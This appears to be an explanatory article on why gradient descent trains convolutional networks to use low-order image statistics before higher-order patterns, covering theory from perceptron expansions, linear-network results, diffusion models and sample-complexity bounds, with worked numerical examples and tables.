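# Why gradient descent learns low-order patterns before abstractions in convolutional networks

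## Convolutional networks, gradient descent and the order of a pattern

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a model, common in image recognition, whose layers slide small sets of shared weights over a grid of pixels. When gradient descent trains a CNN from random weights, the network tends to use simple statistics of the images first, such as the average colour of each class, and combinations of many pixels later. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjecture a broader "distributional simplicity bias", in which any classifier with adjustable weights first uses low-order statistics of its inputs and begins to use higher-order ones as training proceeds.

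### From pixels to a class

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. In CIFAR10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes (planes, cars, birds, cats and so on), each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network turns these into ten scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

The basic operation along the way is a weighted sum over a small patch. The set of weights that does this is a filter. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes a filter's output at row i and column j as

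H[i, j] = u + Σ V[a, b] · X[i + a, j + b],

where X holds the pixel values, V the filter's weights, u is a constant, and a and b each run from −Δ to Δ. With Δ = 1 the patch is three pixels on a side. A filter with weight −1 on one pixel and +1 on its right-hand neighbour returns zero over an area of even brightness and a large value, positive or negative, at a vertical boundary. It is a crude edge detector.

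The weights V do not depend on i or j, so the same filter runs over every position. This is called weight sharing. A three-by-three filter on a colour image has 27 weights however large the image is. Another textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), adds that weight sharing makes the filter's output shift by the same amount as the image, so the filter can detect a feature wherever it falls. A fully connected layer, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, does not take into account which pixels are neighbours. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that scrambling the pixels of every image by one fixed permutation and retraining a fully connected network would leave its accuracy unchanged, even though the images would look like static to a person.

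Each layer has many filters, and the next layer's filters run over their outputs. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, each output would be just a weighted sum of pixels, no matter how many layers the network had.

Stacking layers also widens the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a unit (one filter's output at one position). Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derived its size in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. If every filter moves one pixel at a time, the width of the field is one plus the sum of (k − 1) over the layers, where k is the width of each layer's filters. One layer of three-by-three filters spans 3 pixels, two layers span 5, and five layers span 11. Filters that move several pixels at a time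 multiply the growth in all later layers. By this calculation, the final units of AlexNet, an early large CNN, have a field 195 pixels wide, and those of the deeper ResNet-50 have a field 483 pixels wide, which is usually wider than the image. Pixels near the centre of the field carry more weight because more paths lead from them to the unit.

In trained networks, the filters of early layers resemble edge detectors, and those of later layers respond to shapes closer to whole objects. An abstraction is a feature built from other features over several steps, such as an object part or an object. The dispute here is only about when a feature appears during training, not where it sits in the finished network.

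### A step of gradient descent

Training starts from weights that a random number generator supplies, so at first each filter computes an arbitrary mixture of its pixels. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves all weights a short distance the opposite way:

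new weights = old weights − η · gradient,

where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images at each step. In most of their CIFAR10 runs Refinetti and colleagues used batches of 128 images, a learning rate of 0.005 and 200 passes through the training set.

For the simplest model, one weighted sum w·x with a squared loss, Theodosis's lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* give the updated weights after a gradient descent step as w − η(w·x − y)x, where x is the image and y its label. Each weight moves in proportion to the error times the value of its pixel. Over many images, a weight's net movement therefore depends on how its pixel and the error vary together, which is why correlations with the label play such a large part in theories of what networks learn first.

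Training can also stall on a plateau, a stretch in which the loss hardly falls. One possible cause is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving the weights in some direction would still lower the loss. Another is a local minimum, where no small change of the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum is spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere. The loss curve can stay flat for a long time in either case, so the curve alone does not show whether the network is slowly passing a saddle point, after which the loss will start falling again, or is stuck in a spurious local minimum.

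### The order of a pattern

The order of a pattern is the number of pixel values one must consider together to learn anything about the label from the pattern.

Let every pixel be either +1 (bright) or −1 (dark). Two neighbouring pixels, x1 and x2, are independent, and each is bright half of the time. The label is their product, y = x1x2, which is −1 exactly when there is an edge between them, regardless of which side is bright. A third pixel, x3, agrees with y in a random 80 percent of images. It could be a background pixel that is usually bright in one class and usually dark in the other.

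Write E[...] for the average over all images. Since the square of +1 or −1 is 1, the correlations with the label are:

- E[y x1] = E[x1² x2] = E[x2] = 0, and by the same argument E[y x2] = 0.
- E[y x1 x2] = E[x1² x2²] = 1.
- E[y x3] = 0.8 · (+1) + 0.2 · (−1) = 0.6.

Knowing only x1 or only x2 leaves both labels equally likely. No weighted sum of the two correlates with y either, because neither pixel does on its own. The pair is therefore a second-order feature. The pixel x3 is a first-order feature, which a weighted sum of single pixel values can detect. Fitting a weighted sum of all three pixels to y by least squares gives weights of 0, 0 and 0.6 for x1, x2 and x3.

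Theodosis proves the general case for products of two or more independent pixels. If one pixel in the product is held fixed, flipping any other reverses the label, so each value of the fixed pixel occurs equally often with both labels. A product of k independent pixels thus has order k, and no smaller selection of its pixels helps predict the label.

Low order is no sign of quality. A rule that reads only x3 gets 80 percent of images right, and the product x1x2 gets all of them. Nor is the product hard for a CNN to represent. Two filters and a constant suffice:

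x1x2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − 1.

If the pixels agree, one of the two units outputs 2 and the other 0, which gives +1. If they differ, both output 0, which gives −1. The second-order feature is delayed because gradient descent has to find these weights from a random start, where the gradient toward x3 is typically stronger.

The same example can be described using class statistics, as most of the experiments do. The mean of x3 is +0.6 in the class y = +1 and −0.6 in the other class. The means of x1 and x2 are zero in both classes, but the mean of x1x2 is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A first-order feature is thus a difference between class means. The second-order feature appears only in how pixels vary together within each class.

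A moment is the average of a product of pixel values, and its order is the number of factors in the product. A cumulant is the part of a moment that lower-order moments don't account for. For two pixels, it is the covariance, E[x1x2] − E[x1]E[x2]. If two pixels are bright in nearly every photograph of a ship, their average product is high merely because each mean is high, and the covariance subtracts that part. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conjectured learning sequence as differences in class means, then covariance structure, and only later higher-order cumulants. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) gives coskewness and cokurtosis, the cumulants of orders three and four, as examples of these higher-order cumulants.

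### Five meanings of "simple"

Writers on this subject use "simple" for at least five properties of a pattern. These properties often occur together in photographs, so it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

A blue background is an example of an image pattern with low statistical order, in the sense just defined. When Refinetti and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR10 into two groups, they put birds and ships together because pictures of both typically have blue backgrounds. The blue value of a single background pixel already carries some information about which group an image belongs to.

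*Small spatial extent* means that the pattern fits in a small patch. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, gives edges and textures as examples, since they depend only on pixel intensities in a small region. A pattern's extent does not determine its order. The edge between x1 and x2 is two pixels wide and has order two, while a blue tint can cover the whole picture and has order one.

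*Low spatial frequency* means that brightness changes slowly from one pixel to the next. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Frequency Principle* that an image of constant intensity has only zero frequency and that a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. A faint one-pixel checkerboard, added in the same position to every image of one class, has the highest frequency the pixel grid allows, but it is a first-order feature because it shifts the mean of every pixel in that class.

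In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) separate order from spatial frequency more systematically. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only the phases carry the higher-order correlations, including those that form edges. This holds for both coarse and fine waves. When the researchers combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy bird.

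*Smoothness of the learned function* concerns how the network's output changes when its input changes. Xu and colleagues call this response frequency, to distinguish it from frequency within the image. They claim that networks often fit the slowly varying part of a target first. For example, a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x) comes close to sin(x) before it matches the whole function. The total amount of ink near the centre is a smooth criterion for telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, because altering one pixel barely changes it. The parity of a set of pixels (the product of their ±1 values) is not smooth, because flipping any one of them reverses the answer.

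The function in the parity example is neither smooth nor low-order, but the two properties don't always go together. Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single artificial neuron whose boundary between two classes stayed a straight line throughout training. Its function never became more complex, but the angle of the line came to depend on statistics of increasing order. Biderman and colleagues likewise treat the bias toward low-frequency functions and the bias toward low-order statistics as two findings, neither of which is a straightforward generalisation of the other.

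*Few processing steps* means a short chain of layers can compute the feature. Detecting an edge takes one filter. Detecting a head, which Theodosis mentions as a feature researchers found deeper in a vision network, takes features made from other features. But high-order features do not always require depth. A single layer of at most 400 ReLU units, followed by a weighted sum, can compute the parity of 100 pixels.

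The disagreements are easier to see side by side. The last column assumes that one layer may span the whole image.

| Pattern | Order | Extent | Spatial frequency | Effect of changing one relevant pixel | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue tint over the picture | 1 | Whole image | Lowest | Slight | One weighted sum |
| Faint checkerboard in a fixed position | 1 | Whole image | Highest | Slight | One weighted sum |
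| Edge between x1 and x2, either side bright | 2 | Two pixels | High when the edge is present | Reverses the label | One ReLU layer and a sum |
| Parity of 100 scattered pixels | 100 | Whole image | None in particular | Reverses the label | One ReLU layer and a sum |

Informal accounts tend to merge some of these columns. A commenter on the forum post *Illustration of what non-robust features might look like* proposes that small-scale features and textures come to dominate in CNNs because they "optimize faster due to requiring less layers". This combines small extent with few steps, but the link between them comes from the architecture. In a network made only of three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time, no unit covers the full width of a 32-pixel image until the sixteenth layer, so even the image's average tint, a first-order feature, takes sixteen layers to collect in one unit.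 A layer that averages over all positions at once can compute it in one step.

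## The first updates follow class means and covariances

According to the statistical explanation, the learning order comes from the form of the gradient. While a network's weights are small, a gradient step depends on the images mainly through averages of single pixel values and of products of two pixel values, so these statistics shape the weights first. The distributional simplicity bias generalises this idea to any classifier trained by SGD. Refinetti and colleagues' theoretical evidence for it comes from a single artificial neuron, for which they could work out each stage of learning by hand.

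### One neuron, order by order

The neuron, or perceptron, computes a weighted sum of D inputs, λ = w·x/√D, and outputs σ(λ), where σ is a smooth S-shaped function. The labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common, and each input averages zero over the whole data set. In the toy data, the first two inputs are uniformly distributed within a rectangle, with a different rectangle for each class. All other inputs are Gaussian noise. A line parallel to the x1 axis separates the two rectangles.

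For a squared loss, the average effect of many small gradient steps on weight i is

dw_i/dt = η E[(y − σ(λ)) σ′(λ) x_i],

where σ′ is the slope of σ and η absorbs constant factors. (The paper prints this equation without the minus sign of gradient descent and therefore calls the first update "anti-Hebbian". With the correct sign, the weights grow towards the right classifier.)

The next step replaces σ with its power series, β0 + β1λ + β2λ² + ... Each power of λ adds one factor of w and one input value, so a term with k factors of w contains averages of products of k + 1 inputs. When w is small, the terms with few factors of w dominate, and they contain only low-order statistics.

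Among the terms with no factor of w, only β1 E[y x_i] is nonzero, because the inputs have mean zero. This term is proportional to the difference between the two class means in coordinate i. If m is the vector of these differences, the weights grow in the direction of m. No term at this order limits their growth, but their direction settles. The result is a "naïve" classifier, whose boundary is perpendicular to the line between the class means.

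Terms with one factor of w add a brake:

dw/dt ∝ a m − b K w.

Here a and b are positive constants, and K is the matrix of averages E[x_i x_j] over both classes together. The weights stop changing when K w is a multiple of m. K equals S + mmᵀ/4, where S is the covariance matrix within each class (the same for both rectangles). Since mmᵀw is always a multiple of m, S w must be one too, so the weights converge to the direction S⁻¹m. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier in statistics. It gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class differ a lot.

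Terms with two factors of w contain products of three inputs. These products add no new information here because each rectangle is symmetric about its centre. Skewed classes would affect the updates at this order.

With three factors of w, fourth-order moments enter. Their new part is the fourth cumulant C within the classes. The resting condition becomes

c1 m = c2 S w + c3 C[w, w, w],

where C[w, w, w] is the cumulant multiplied by the weights three times. For Gaussian classes C is zero, and the neuron stays at Fisher's discriminant. If C is small, the weights shift from w₁ = S⁻¹m by an amount proportional to −S⁻¹C[w₁, w₁, w₁]. For the rectangles, this shift turns the boundary towards the perfect line. The choice of statistic matters: when the researchers put the full fourth moment in place of the cumulant, the correction pointed the wrong way.

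In simulations, the neuron's weights first lined up with m and then turned towards the discriminant, as the expansion predicts. The researchers also trained neurons on two Gaussian imitations of the rectangles, one matching only their means and the other matching both their means and covariances. At first, all the neurons made the same number of errors on the real rectangles. The neuron trained on the means-only imitation then stopped at the naïve classifier, and the one trained on the other imitation stopped at the discriminant. Only the neuron trained on the real rectangles reached zero error.

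### A two-pixel example

As a made-up example, suppose pixel 1 lies on an object and pixel 2 on the background beside it, with brightness measured relative to the overall average. The class means are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so their difference is m = (2, 1). Within each class, each pixel has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because stronger light brightens both.

The first direction is (2, 1). Both pixels get a positive weight because both are brighter, on average, in the first class.

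The second direction must satisfy S w ∝ m. The vector (2, −1) does, since

S(2, −1) = (2 − 0.8, 1.6 − 1) = (1.2, 0.6) = 0.6 m.

The weight on the background pixel has changed sign. The classifier now uses that pixel's brightness as an estimate of the lighting and subtracts it from the object pixel's brightness.

The table shows the turn during a run of gradient descent on a plain weighted sum. The weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the squared loss is averaged over all images. The accuracies assume Gaussian classes.

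| Step | Weight on object pixel | Weight on background pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 82% |
| 17 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 84% |
| Limit | 0.74 | −0.37 | 87% |

The background pixel's weight has the wrong sign for 16 steps because the pixel's class means affect the weight before its covariance with the other pixel does.

### The order of a statistic and the order of a pattern

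The neuron's boundary stays a straight line throughout training. For the rectangles, the perfect boundary runs parallel to the x1 axis, so the final rule only compares x2 with a threshold, which makes it a first-order feature. The fourth cumulant helped the neuron find the right weights for this feature but did not produce a fourth-order one. The neuron could never learn the edge y = x1x2 from the earlier example, because no weighted sum can detect it.

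"Using the covariance" can therefore mean two things. In the two-pixel example, both classes have the same covariance, which corrects a rule based on the means. In the edge example, the covariance differs between the classes, and a feature that detects this difference is second-order. The expansion contains a term for such differences, 2β2 Σ_j E[y x_i x_j] w_j, but it is zero for the rectangles. The term is also proportional to weights that are small at the start, so early updates toward a second-order feature are weak.

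Ricci and colleagues tested the case where covariances differ by training a fully connected two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. In a copy of the test set, they swapped the Fourier phases, which carry the higher-order correlations, between the two classes. Early in training the network did about equally well on both versions, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped version, which means it had begun to use phases. This supports the claim that a network able to represent both second-order and higher-order statistics learns the second-order ones first, although this network was not convolutional.

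Higher-order statistics carry information about image classes. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) turned handwritten digits into black-and-white images and calculated how often two pixels at a given offset are both white. They then added a third pixel at a fixed offset, and the three-pixel statistics separated digits such as 4 and 7 distinctly better than the two-pixel statistics did. This calculation shows that the information is available, but not when or whether a network uses it. Batterman and Woodward also compare the neuron's sequence to calculations in quantum field theory that start from a Gaussian field and add corrections for higher-order correlations. The analogy fits well because the neuron's derivation is an expansion of this kind.

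### Before the pixels matter

The toy data don't show an even earlier stage, in which a model learns the best constant output, regardless of its input. When labels of +1 and −1 are equally common, that constant is zero, and a neuron with small weights already starts near it. If 90 percent of the labels were +1, the best constant under a squared loss would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the model could lower its loss a good deal without using any pixels.

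Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks tend to learn the optimal constant solution first. Under a squared loss, this solution is the average label. For ten equally common classes, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it gives every class a score of 0.1. Moving to these scores from zero lowers the squared error per image from 1 to 0.9, but accuracy stays at chance, so a plot of accuracy alone would not show this stage.

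Their proof concerns linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, and which include bias terms, adjustable constants like the u in the filter formula. A bias in the first layer acts like an extra pixel that equals 1 in every image, so its correlation with the labels is the average label. Rubruck and colleagues prove that if the images and labels meet a symmetry condition, this constant direction has the strongest input-output correlation. Linear networks learn stronger correlations faster, so they learn the constant first, even if the bias starts at zero.

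Real images meet the symmetry condition only approximately, but the researchers saw the same stage in CNNs trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and photographs of faces. At first the outputs moved towards the average label and hardly differed from image to image.

CNNs without bias terms still went through the constant stage, in which they move towards the average label. Images in these datasets resemble one another, so what they share can act as the constant pixel. To check this, the researchers copied each digit class into its own part of a larger image, which eliminated the correlations between classes. The CNNs without bias terms then no longer moved towards the average label. Gradient descent alone therefore does not guarantee the constant stage, which also depends on the data or the architecture.

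### From one neuron to a CNN

Refinetti and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not readily extend even to two layers. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove the closest theorem for larger networks in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. It states that early in training, a fully connected two-layer network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model trained alongside it. The theorem covers ReLU and most other common nonlinear functions, and its only assumption about the labels is that they are bounded.

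This result matters here because a linear model with a squared loss depends on its training data only through averages of the labels, inputs, input-label products and products of two inputs. In a two-class problem, these amount to class frequencies, class means and the pooled second moments K. While the two models agree, the network's predictions reflect little else about the data. (If the output layer trains too, the linear model also needs the overall length of the input vector as a feature.)

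When only the first layer trains, the network's agreement with the linear model lasts for a number of steps proportional to d log d/η, where d is the input dimension and η is the learning rate. If the inputs vary enough in every direction, that is long enough for the linear model to get close to its best solution. This result requires the number of hidden units and the number of training examples to grow somewhat faster than d. Unlike theories of extremely wide networks, it does not require the weights to stay close to their starting values for the rest of training.

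The assumptions about the inputs are harder to meet. The inputs must be mixtures of independent variables, and no single direction may account for a large share of the total variance. Photographs violate the second condition because a few coarse patterns of light and dark account for much of their variance.

Hu and colleagues prove less for CNNs. They consider one convolutional layer with infinitely many filters and a smooth nonlinear function, and show that its neural tangent kernel, the similarity measure that governs its early training, is close to that of a linear model. They assume that the filters widen faster than the square root of the number of pixels as the images grow, which excludes filters that stay three pixels wide.

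The evidence for deeper CNNs is experimental. Hu and colleagues shrank CIFAR10 photographs of cats and horses to 8 by 8 pixels and trained a CNN with four hidden layers on 10,000 of them. As predicted, its test loss was almost identical to the linear model's for about 1,000 steps, and then the CNN began to fit the part of the labels that the linear model could not.

The perceptron calculation gives a mechanism for the first steps, but the bias in deep networks is still a conjecture with experimental support. A more general argument would expand the network's output in powers of the change in its weights, since any smooth model is at first linear in that change, then quadratic, and so on, much like the neuron. Refinetti and colleagues point out that this expansion breaks down early when a network learns new features. In their CIFAR10 experiments, networks trained on real images and networks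 trained on the closest imitation of them agreed for almost the entire run, far longer than the expansion could explain.

### The loss as a sum over moments

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* approaches the problem through the loss and leaves the weights out of the expansion. Let L(x) be the loss on image x, and let μ be the average image. If L is smooth enough to equal its own power series around μ, averaging that series over all images gives, for two pixels,

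E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ L₁₁ Var(x1) + ½ L₂₂ Var(x2) + L₁₂ Cov(x1, x2) + higher orders.

The subscripts on L denote derivatives with respect to the pixels, taken at the mean μ. There is no first-order term because deviations from the mean average to zero, so the mean enters through the point where the derivatives are taken. The terms of order n contain averages of products of n deviations, and their sum is multiplied by 1/n!.

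The paper argues that this factor makes the low orders dominate at a random start. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, multiplying more of them gives a smaller product. For independent pixels that average 0.5, the average product of n pixels is 0.5ⁿ. The number of possible products grows with n, and the paper assumes that these two effects roughly cancel, which leaves the factorial. Low orders then account for most of the loss, so gradient descent is likely to work on them until doing so reduces the loss little further. As training changes the derivatives of L, the higher orders become important, roughly one after another.

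This argument does not involve filters or layers, which explains why the order might be similar across many architectures. But its assumptions are strong. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and the derivatives are not guaranteed to be of moderate size at a random initialisation.

Under the paper's assumptions, the factor 1/n! limits the total contribution of order n, but it does not penalize any particular pattern of n different pixels. The sum for order n counts all n! orderings of those pixels separately, which cancels the 1/n!. This is why the covariance in the formula above has a coefficient of 1 while the variances have ½. The average product of the deviations of three different pixels likewise has a coefficient of 1. If gradient descent is slow to find a given high-order pattern, the reason must lie in the derivatives of L at the random start.

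ReLU poses a further problem because it has a corner at zero, where a power series cannot represent it. The paper notes that smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. However, closer approximations bend more sharply, which makes their high-order derivatives larger and narrows the range over which their power series are valid. The argument needs to control both. The paper presents the expansion as motivation for the bias, and its main evidence comes from experiments with edited and synthetic images.

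### The same order without labels

All the results so far involve networks that predict labels. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) tested whether the same order appears without labels in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from pure noise. The images aren't divided into classes, so the relevant statistics are the mean and covariance of the whole dataset.

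They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, on greyscale CIFAR10 images. During training they tested it on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. Its loss was the same on both for about the first 1,000 steps. It then did better on the real images, which means that it had started to use higher-order correlations. They found the same sequence with photographs of faces. This extends the evidence to a convolutional network with a different task and loss.

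Their proof is for a much simpler model, a denoiser with one neuron. Each artificial image has d values and the form

x = √βu · λ · u + √βv · ν · v + noise.

Here u and v are fixed directions, λ is a Gaussian random number, ν is a random sign, and βu and βv set the strength of the two signals. The data have extra variance along u, which appears in the covariance. The variance along v is the same as in an ordinary direction, and the signal first appears in the fourth cumulant. Bardone and colleagues prove that SGD finds u after slightly more than d samples, up to logarithmic factors. If λ and ν are independent, SGD needs at least on the order of d³ samples to find v.

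For 32 by 32 greyscale images, d is 1,024 and d³ is about a billion. The theorem gives the right order of learning but far too long a delay. Bardone and colleagues note that even if only d² samples were required, about a million here, that would not fully explain how soon the U-Net began to do better on real images. They also caution against a quantitative comparison, because the U-Net used a different optimiser and the proof keeps the neuron's weight vector at a fixed length. Without that constraint, a single neuron's weights can shrink to zero for many common nonlinear functions, and it then learns neither statistic.

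The delay is much shorter if λ and ν are positively correlated. If the starting weights also lean towards u and v with the same sign, SGD finds v after slightly more than d samples, because learning the easy direction, u, helps it learn the hard one. Bardone and colleagues suspect that the mismatch with the U-Net arises mainly because the d³ result isolates the higher-order signal completely, whereas real images contain both low-order and higher-order structure.

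## Higher-order patterns give almost no gradient at a random start

According to the search-cost explanation, gradient descent is slow to find a particular higher-order pattern because it starts from random filters. A random filter is almost uncorrelated with any particular combination of pixels, so the gradient towards that combination is tiny, and SGD needs many images before this gradient outweighs random noise. The number of images needed depends on the order of the pattern and the number of pixels the filter covers. The expansion of the loss in moments does not explain this delay.

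### One random unit

In the earlier example, y = x1x2 and a third pixel x3 agrees with y in 80 percent of images. We now add d − 3 pixels that are independent coin flips, for a total of d pixels. One hidden unit computes ReLU(w·x), and the output layer multiplies the result by a weight a. Each w_i starts at +1/√d or −1/√d at random.

While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent on a squared loss moves w_i in proportion to a times

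E[y x_i 1(w·x > 0)],

where 1(w·x > 0) equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Call this average the pull on w_i.

The unit is active on half of the images, and whether it is active is almost independent of whether x3 agrees with y. The pull for x3 is therefore about half of 0.6, or 0.3, for any d.

Since y x1 = x2, the pull on w1 is half the average of x2 over the active images. This average differs from zero only because x2 affects whether the unit is active. With d pixels, changing x2 switches the unit on or off only when the contributions of the other pixels cancel, which happens with a probability of about √(2/(πd)). The pull on w1 is half this probability in size, about 0.40/√d, and has the same sign as w2. The pull on w2 has the same size and the sign of w1.

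If a is positive, weights on x1 and x2 that have the same sign therefore reinforce each other, and the unit grows towards ReLU(x1 + x2) or ReLU(−x1 − x2), the two pieces that make up the product. But the gradient on each of these weights is small at first because it depends on the other weight, which starts small. The gradient on the weight for x3 does not depend on another input's weight in this way.

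In a three-by-three colour patch, d is 27 and the pull towards the pair is 0.077, about a quarter of the pull towards x3. In a whole CIFAR10 image, d is 3,072 and that pull is 0.0072, about 1/42 of the pull towards x3. The estimate of the pull is also noisy, because each image contributes 0, +1 or −1 to the average. Over a batch of 128 images, the estimate is off by about 0.06, which is a fifth of the pull towards x3 but almost nine times the pull towards the pair in a whole image. It takes about 3d images, or 9,700 for the whole image, to reduce the error to the size of the pair's pull, but only five to reduce it to the size of the pull towards x3.

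### Longer products

Now let the label be only a product of k independent pixels, y = x1x2…xk. The pull on w1 is the average of x2…xk · 1(w·x > 0). Each further pixel divides the pull by roughly √d, so it shrinks like d^(−(k−1)/2). *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the exact values for weights of equal size. The pull for four pixels is 1/(d − 2) times the pull for two, so for four pixels it is 0.003 when d = 27 and 0.0000023 when d = 3,072.

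For a three-pixel pattern, the gradient is exactly zero. Flipping every pixel of an image leaves x2x3 unchanged but turns an active unit off and an inactive unit on. The average of x2x3 is therefore the same over images that activate the unit as over those that don't, and because the overall average is zero, both averages are zero. The same holds for every odd number of pixels from three up. A single layer of such units could not learn these patterns however long it trained, because ReLU(s) = s/2 + |s|/2, and a sum of these terms contains only first-order and even-order patterns. Adding a constant inside the ReLU breaks the symmetry, and if the constant is about as large as w·x typically is, the gradient is of order 1/d.

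A different nonlinear function would not rescue the longer products either. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, give a counting argument that applies to any function whose slope is at most 1. Different products of independent pixels are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of a unit's pulls on w1, added up over all possible target products, cannot exceed 1. The number of k-pixel products that include x1 is

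(d − 1)! / ((k − 1)! (d − k)!),

and a random start in a fully connected layer favours none of them. The average squared pull is thus at most one divided by this number. For k = 4 and d = 3,072 the number is 4.8 billion, so the typical pull is at most 0.000014.

### From a weak pull to a number of images

The total number of images SGD needs is harder to work out, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, do this for a simpler target. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is f(v·x), where f is a known function and v is a hidden direction of length 1. A single unit with the same function f has to find v. They use "online" SGD, which uses each example once, and keep the unit's weight vector w at length 1. The overlap m = w·v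 then measures progress, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (found).

The information exponent of a target function f is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial that correlates with f(z), where z is a standard Gaussian variable. These polynomials are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, and each is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. ReLU has exponent 1 and |z| has exponent 2. A small change to the target can remove its lower-order correlations. The function z³ has exponent 1, because E[z · z³] = 3, but z³ − 3z has exponent 3, because its correlation with z is 3 − 3 = 0 and its correlation with z² − 1 is zero by symmetry.

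Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, for exponent k, online SGD needs

- about d examples if k = 1,
- about d log d if k = 2,
- about d^(k−1) if k is 3 or more,

leaving out further logarithmic factors. With fewer examples the overlap stays near zero.

These thresholds come from the way the overlap grows. While m is small, one step changes it by

m_new ≈ m + (δ/d) c m^(k−1),

where δ is the step size and c is a positive constant. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so m starts near 1/√d. For k = 1 the growth doesn't depend on m, and the overlap rises steadily from the first step. For k = 2 it is proportional to m, like compound interest, and climbing from 1/√d to a fixed size takes a number of steps proportional to d log d. For larger k the growth term starts at d^(−(k−1)/2), the same small factor as in the pull towards a product of k pixels.

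Without noise, the overlap for k ≥ 3 would take about d^(k/2)/δ steps to climb, where δ is the step size. But over T steps, random fluctuations in the overlap add up to about δ√T/d, and they hide the signal if they exceed the starting overlap of 1/√d. So δ cannot be much larger than √(d/T). Substituting this value into T = d^(k/2)/δ and solving for T gives d^(k−1).

Nearly all of this time goes into the search. Once the overlap reaches a fixed size, the number of remaining steps is proportional to d, whatever the exponent. In simulations with 3,000 inputs and the target z³ − 3z, Ben Arous and colleagues gave SGD 90 million examples, and it used almost all of the data it needed to get away from zero overlap. When they started it at an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly, as it did for z².

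Ordinary training doesn't fix the length of w. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) drops this constraint and proves that plain SGD still needs at least about d^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 2. The result also covers targets that depend on several hidden directions, such as a product of k Gaussian pixels, whose exponent is k. It holds for networks whose first layer takes weighted sums of all inputs, with any number of layers after it, as long as rare extreme gradients don't dominate training.

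### A patch against a whole image

In these results, d is the number of inputs to one unit. Those inputs cover the whole image in a fully connected network, but only one patch in the first layer of a CNN. The table applies the formulas above to both cases, with natural logarithms and all constants set to 1.

| Exponent | Examples needed | 3×3 colour patch (d = 27) | Whole CIFAR10 image (d = 3,072) |
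|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 27 | 3,072 |
| 2 | d log d | 89 | 25,000 |
| 3 | d² | 729 | 9.4 million |
| 4 | d³ | 19,683 | 29 billion |

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so a run of 200 passes shows the network 10 million images, counting repeats. A fourth-order pattern among pixels anywhere in the image would need about 2,900 such runs. For a pattern inside a patch, the same formula gives less than half of one pass. The theorems hold for large d and ignore constants, so these estimates are not forecasts for a real network, but they differ by a factor of 1.5 million and could be far off without changing which is larger. A CNN should find higher-order patterns among neighbouring pixels, such as edges and corners, far sooner than patterns of the same order among distant pixels.

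Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove a version of this contrast for images that are a row of n pixels, each +1 or −1. The label can be any function of k consecutive pixels, where k grows like log n. A CNN with one hidden layer and filters k pixels wide learns every such function in a number of steps polynomial in n. The counting argument applies to a fully connected network of polynomial size when the label is the product of the k pixels. The initial gradient is then smaller than any fixed power of 1/n, so gradient descent gets stuck where it starts.

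The CNN in this proof, however, hardly changes its filters during training. It starts with so many random filters (more than 2^(k+3), times a logarithmic factor) that each of the 2^k possible patches already has a matching one. The output layer then learns which filters to use. The theorem therefore shows that small patches make brute-force search feasible, but it does not describe a CNN whose filters gradually turn into edge detectors.

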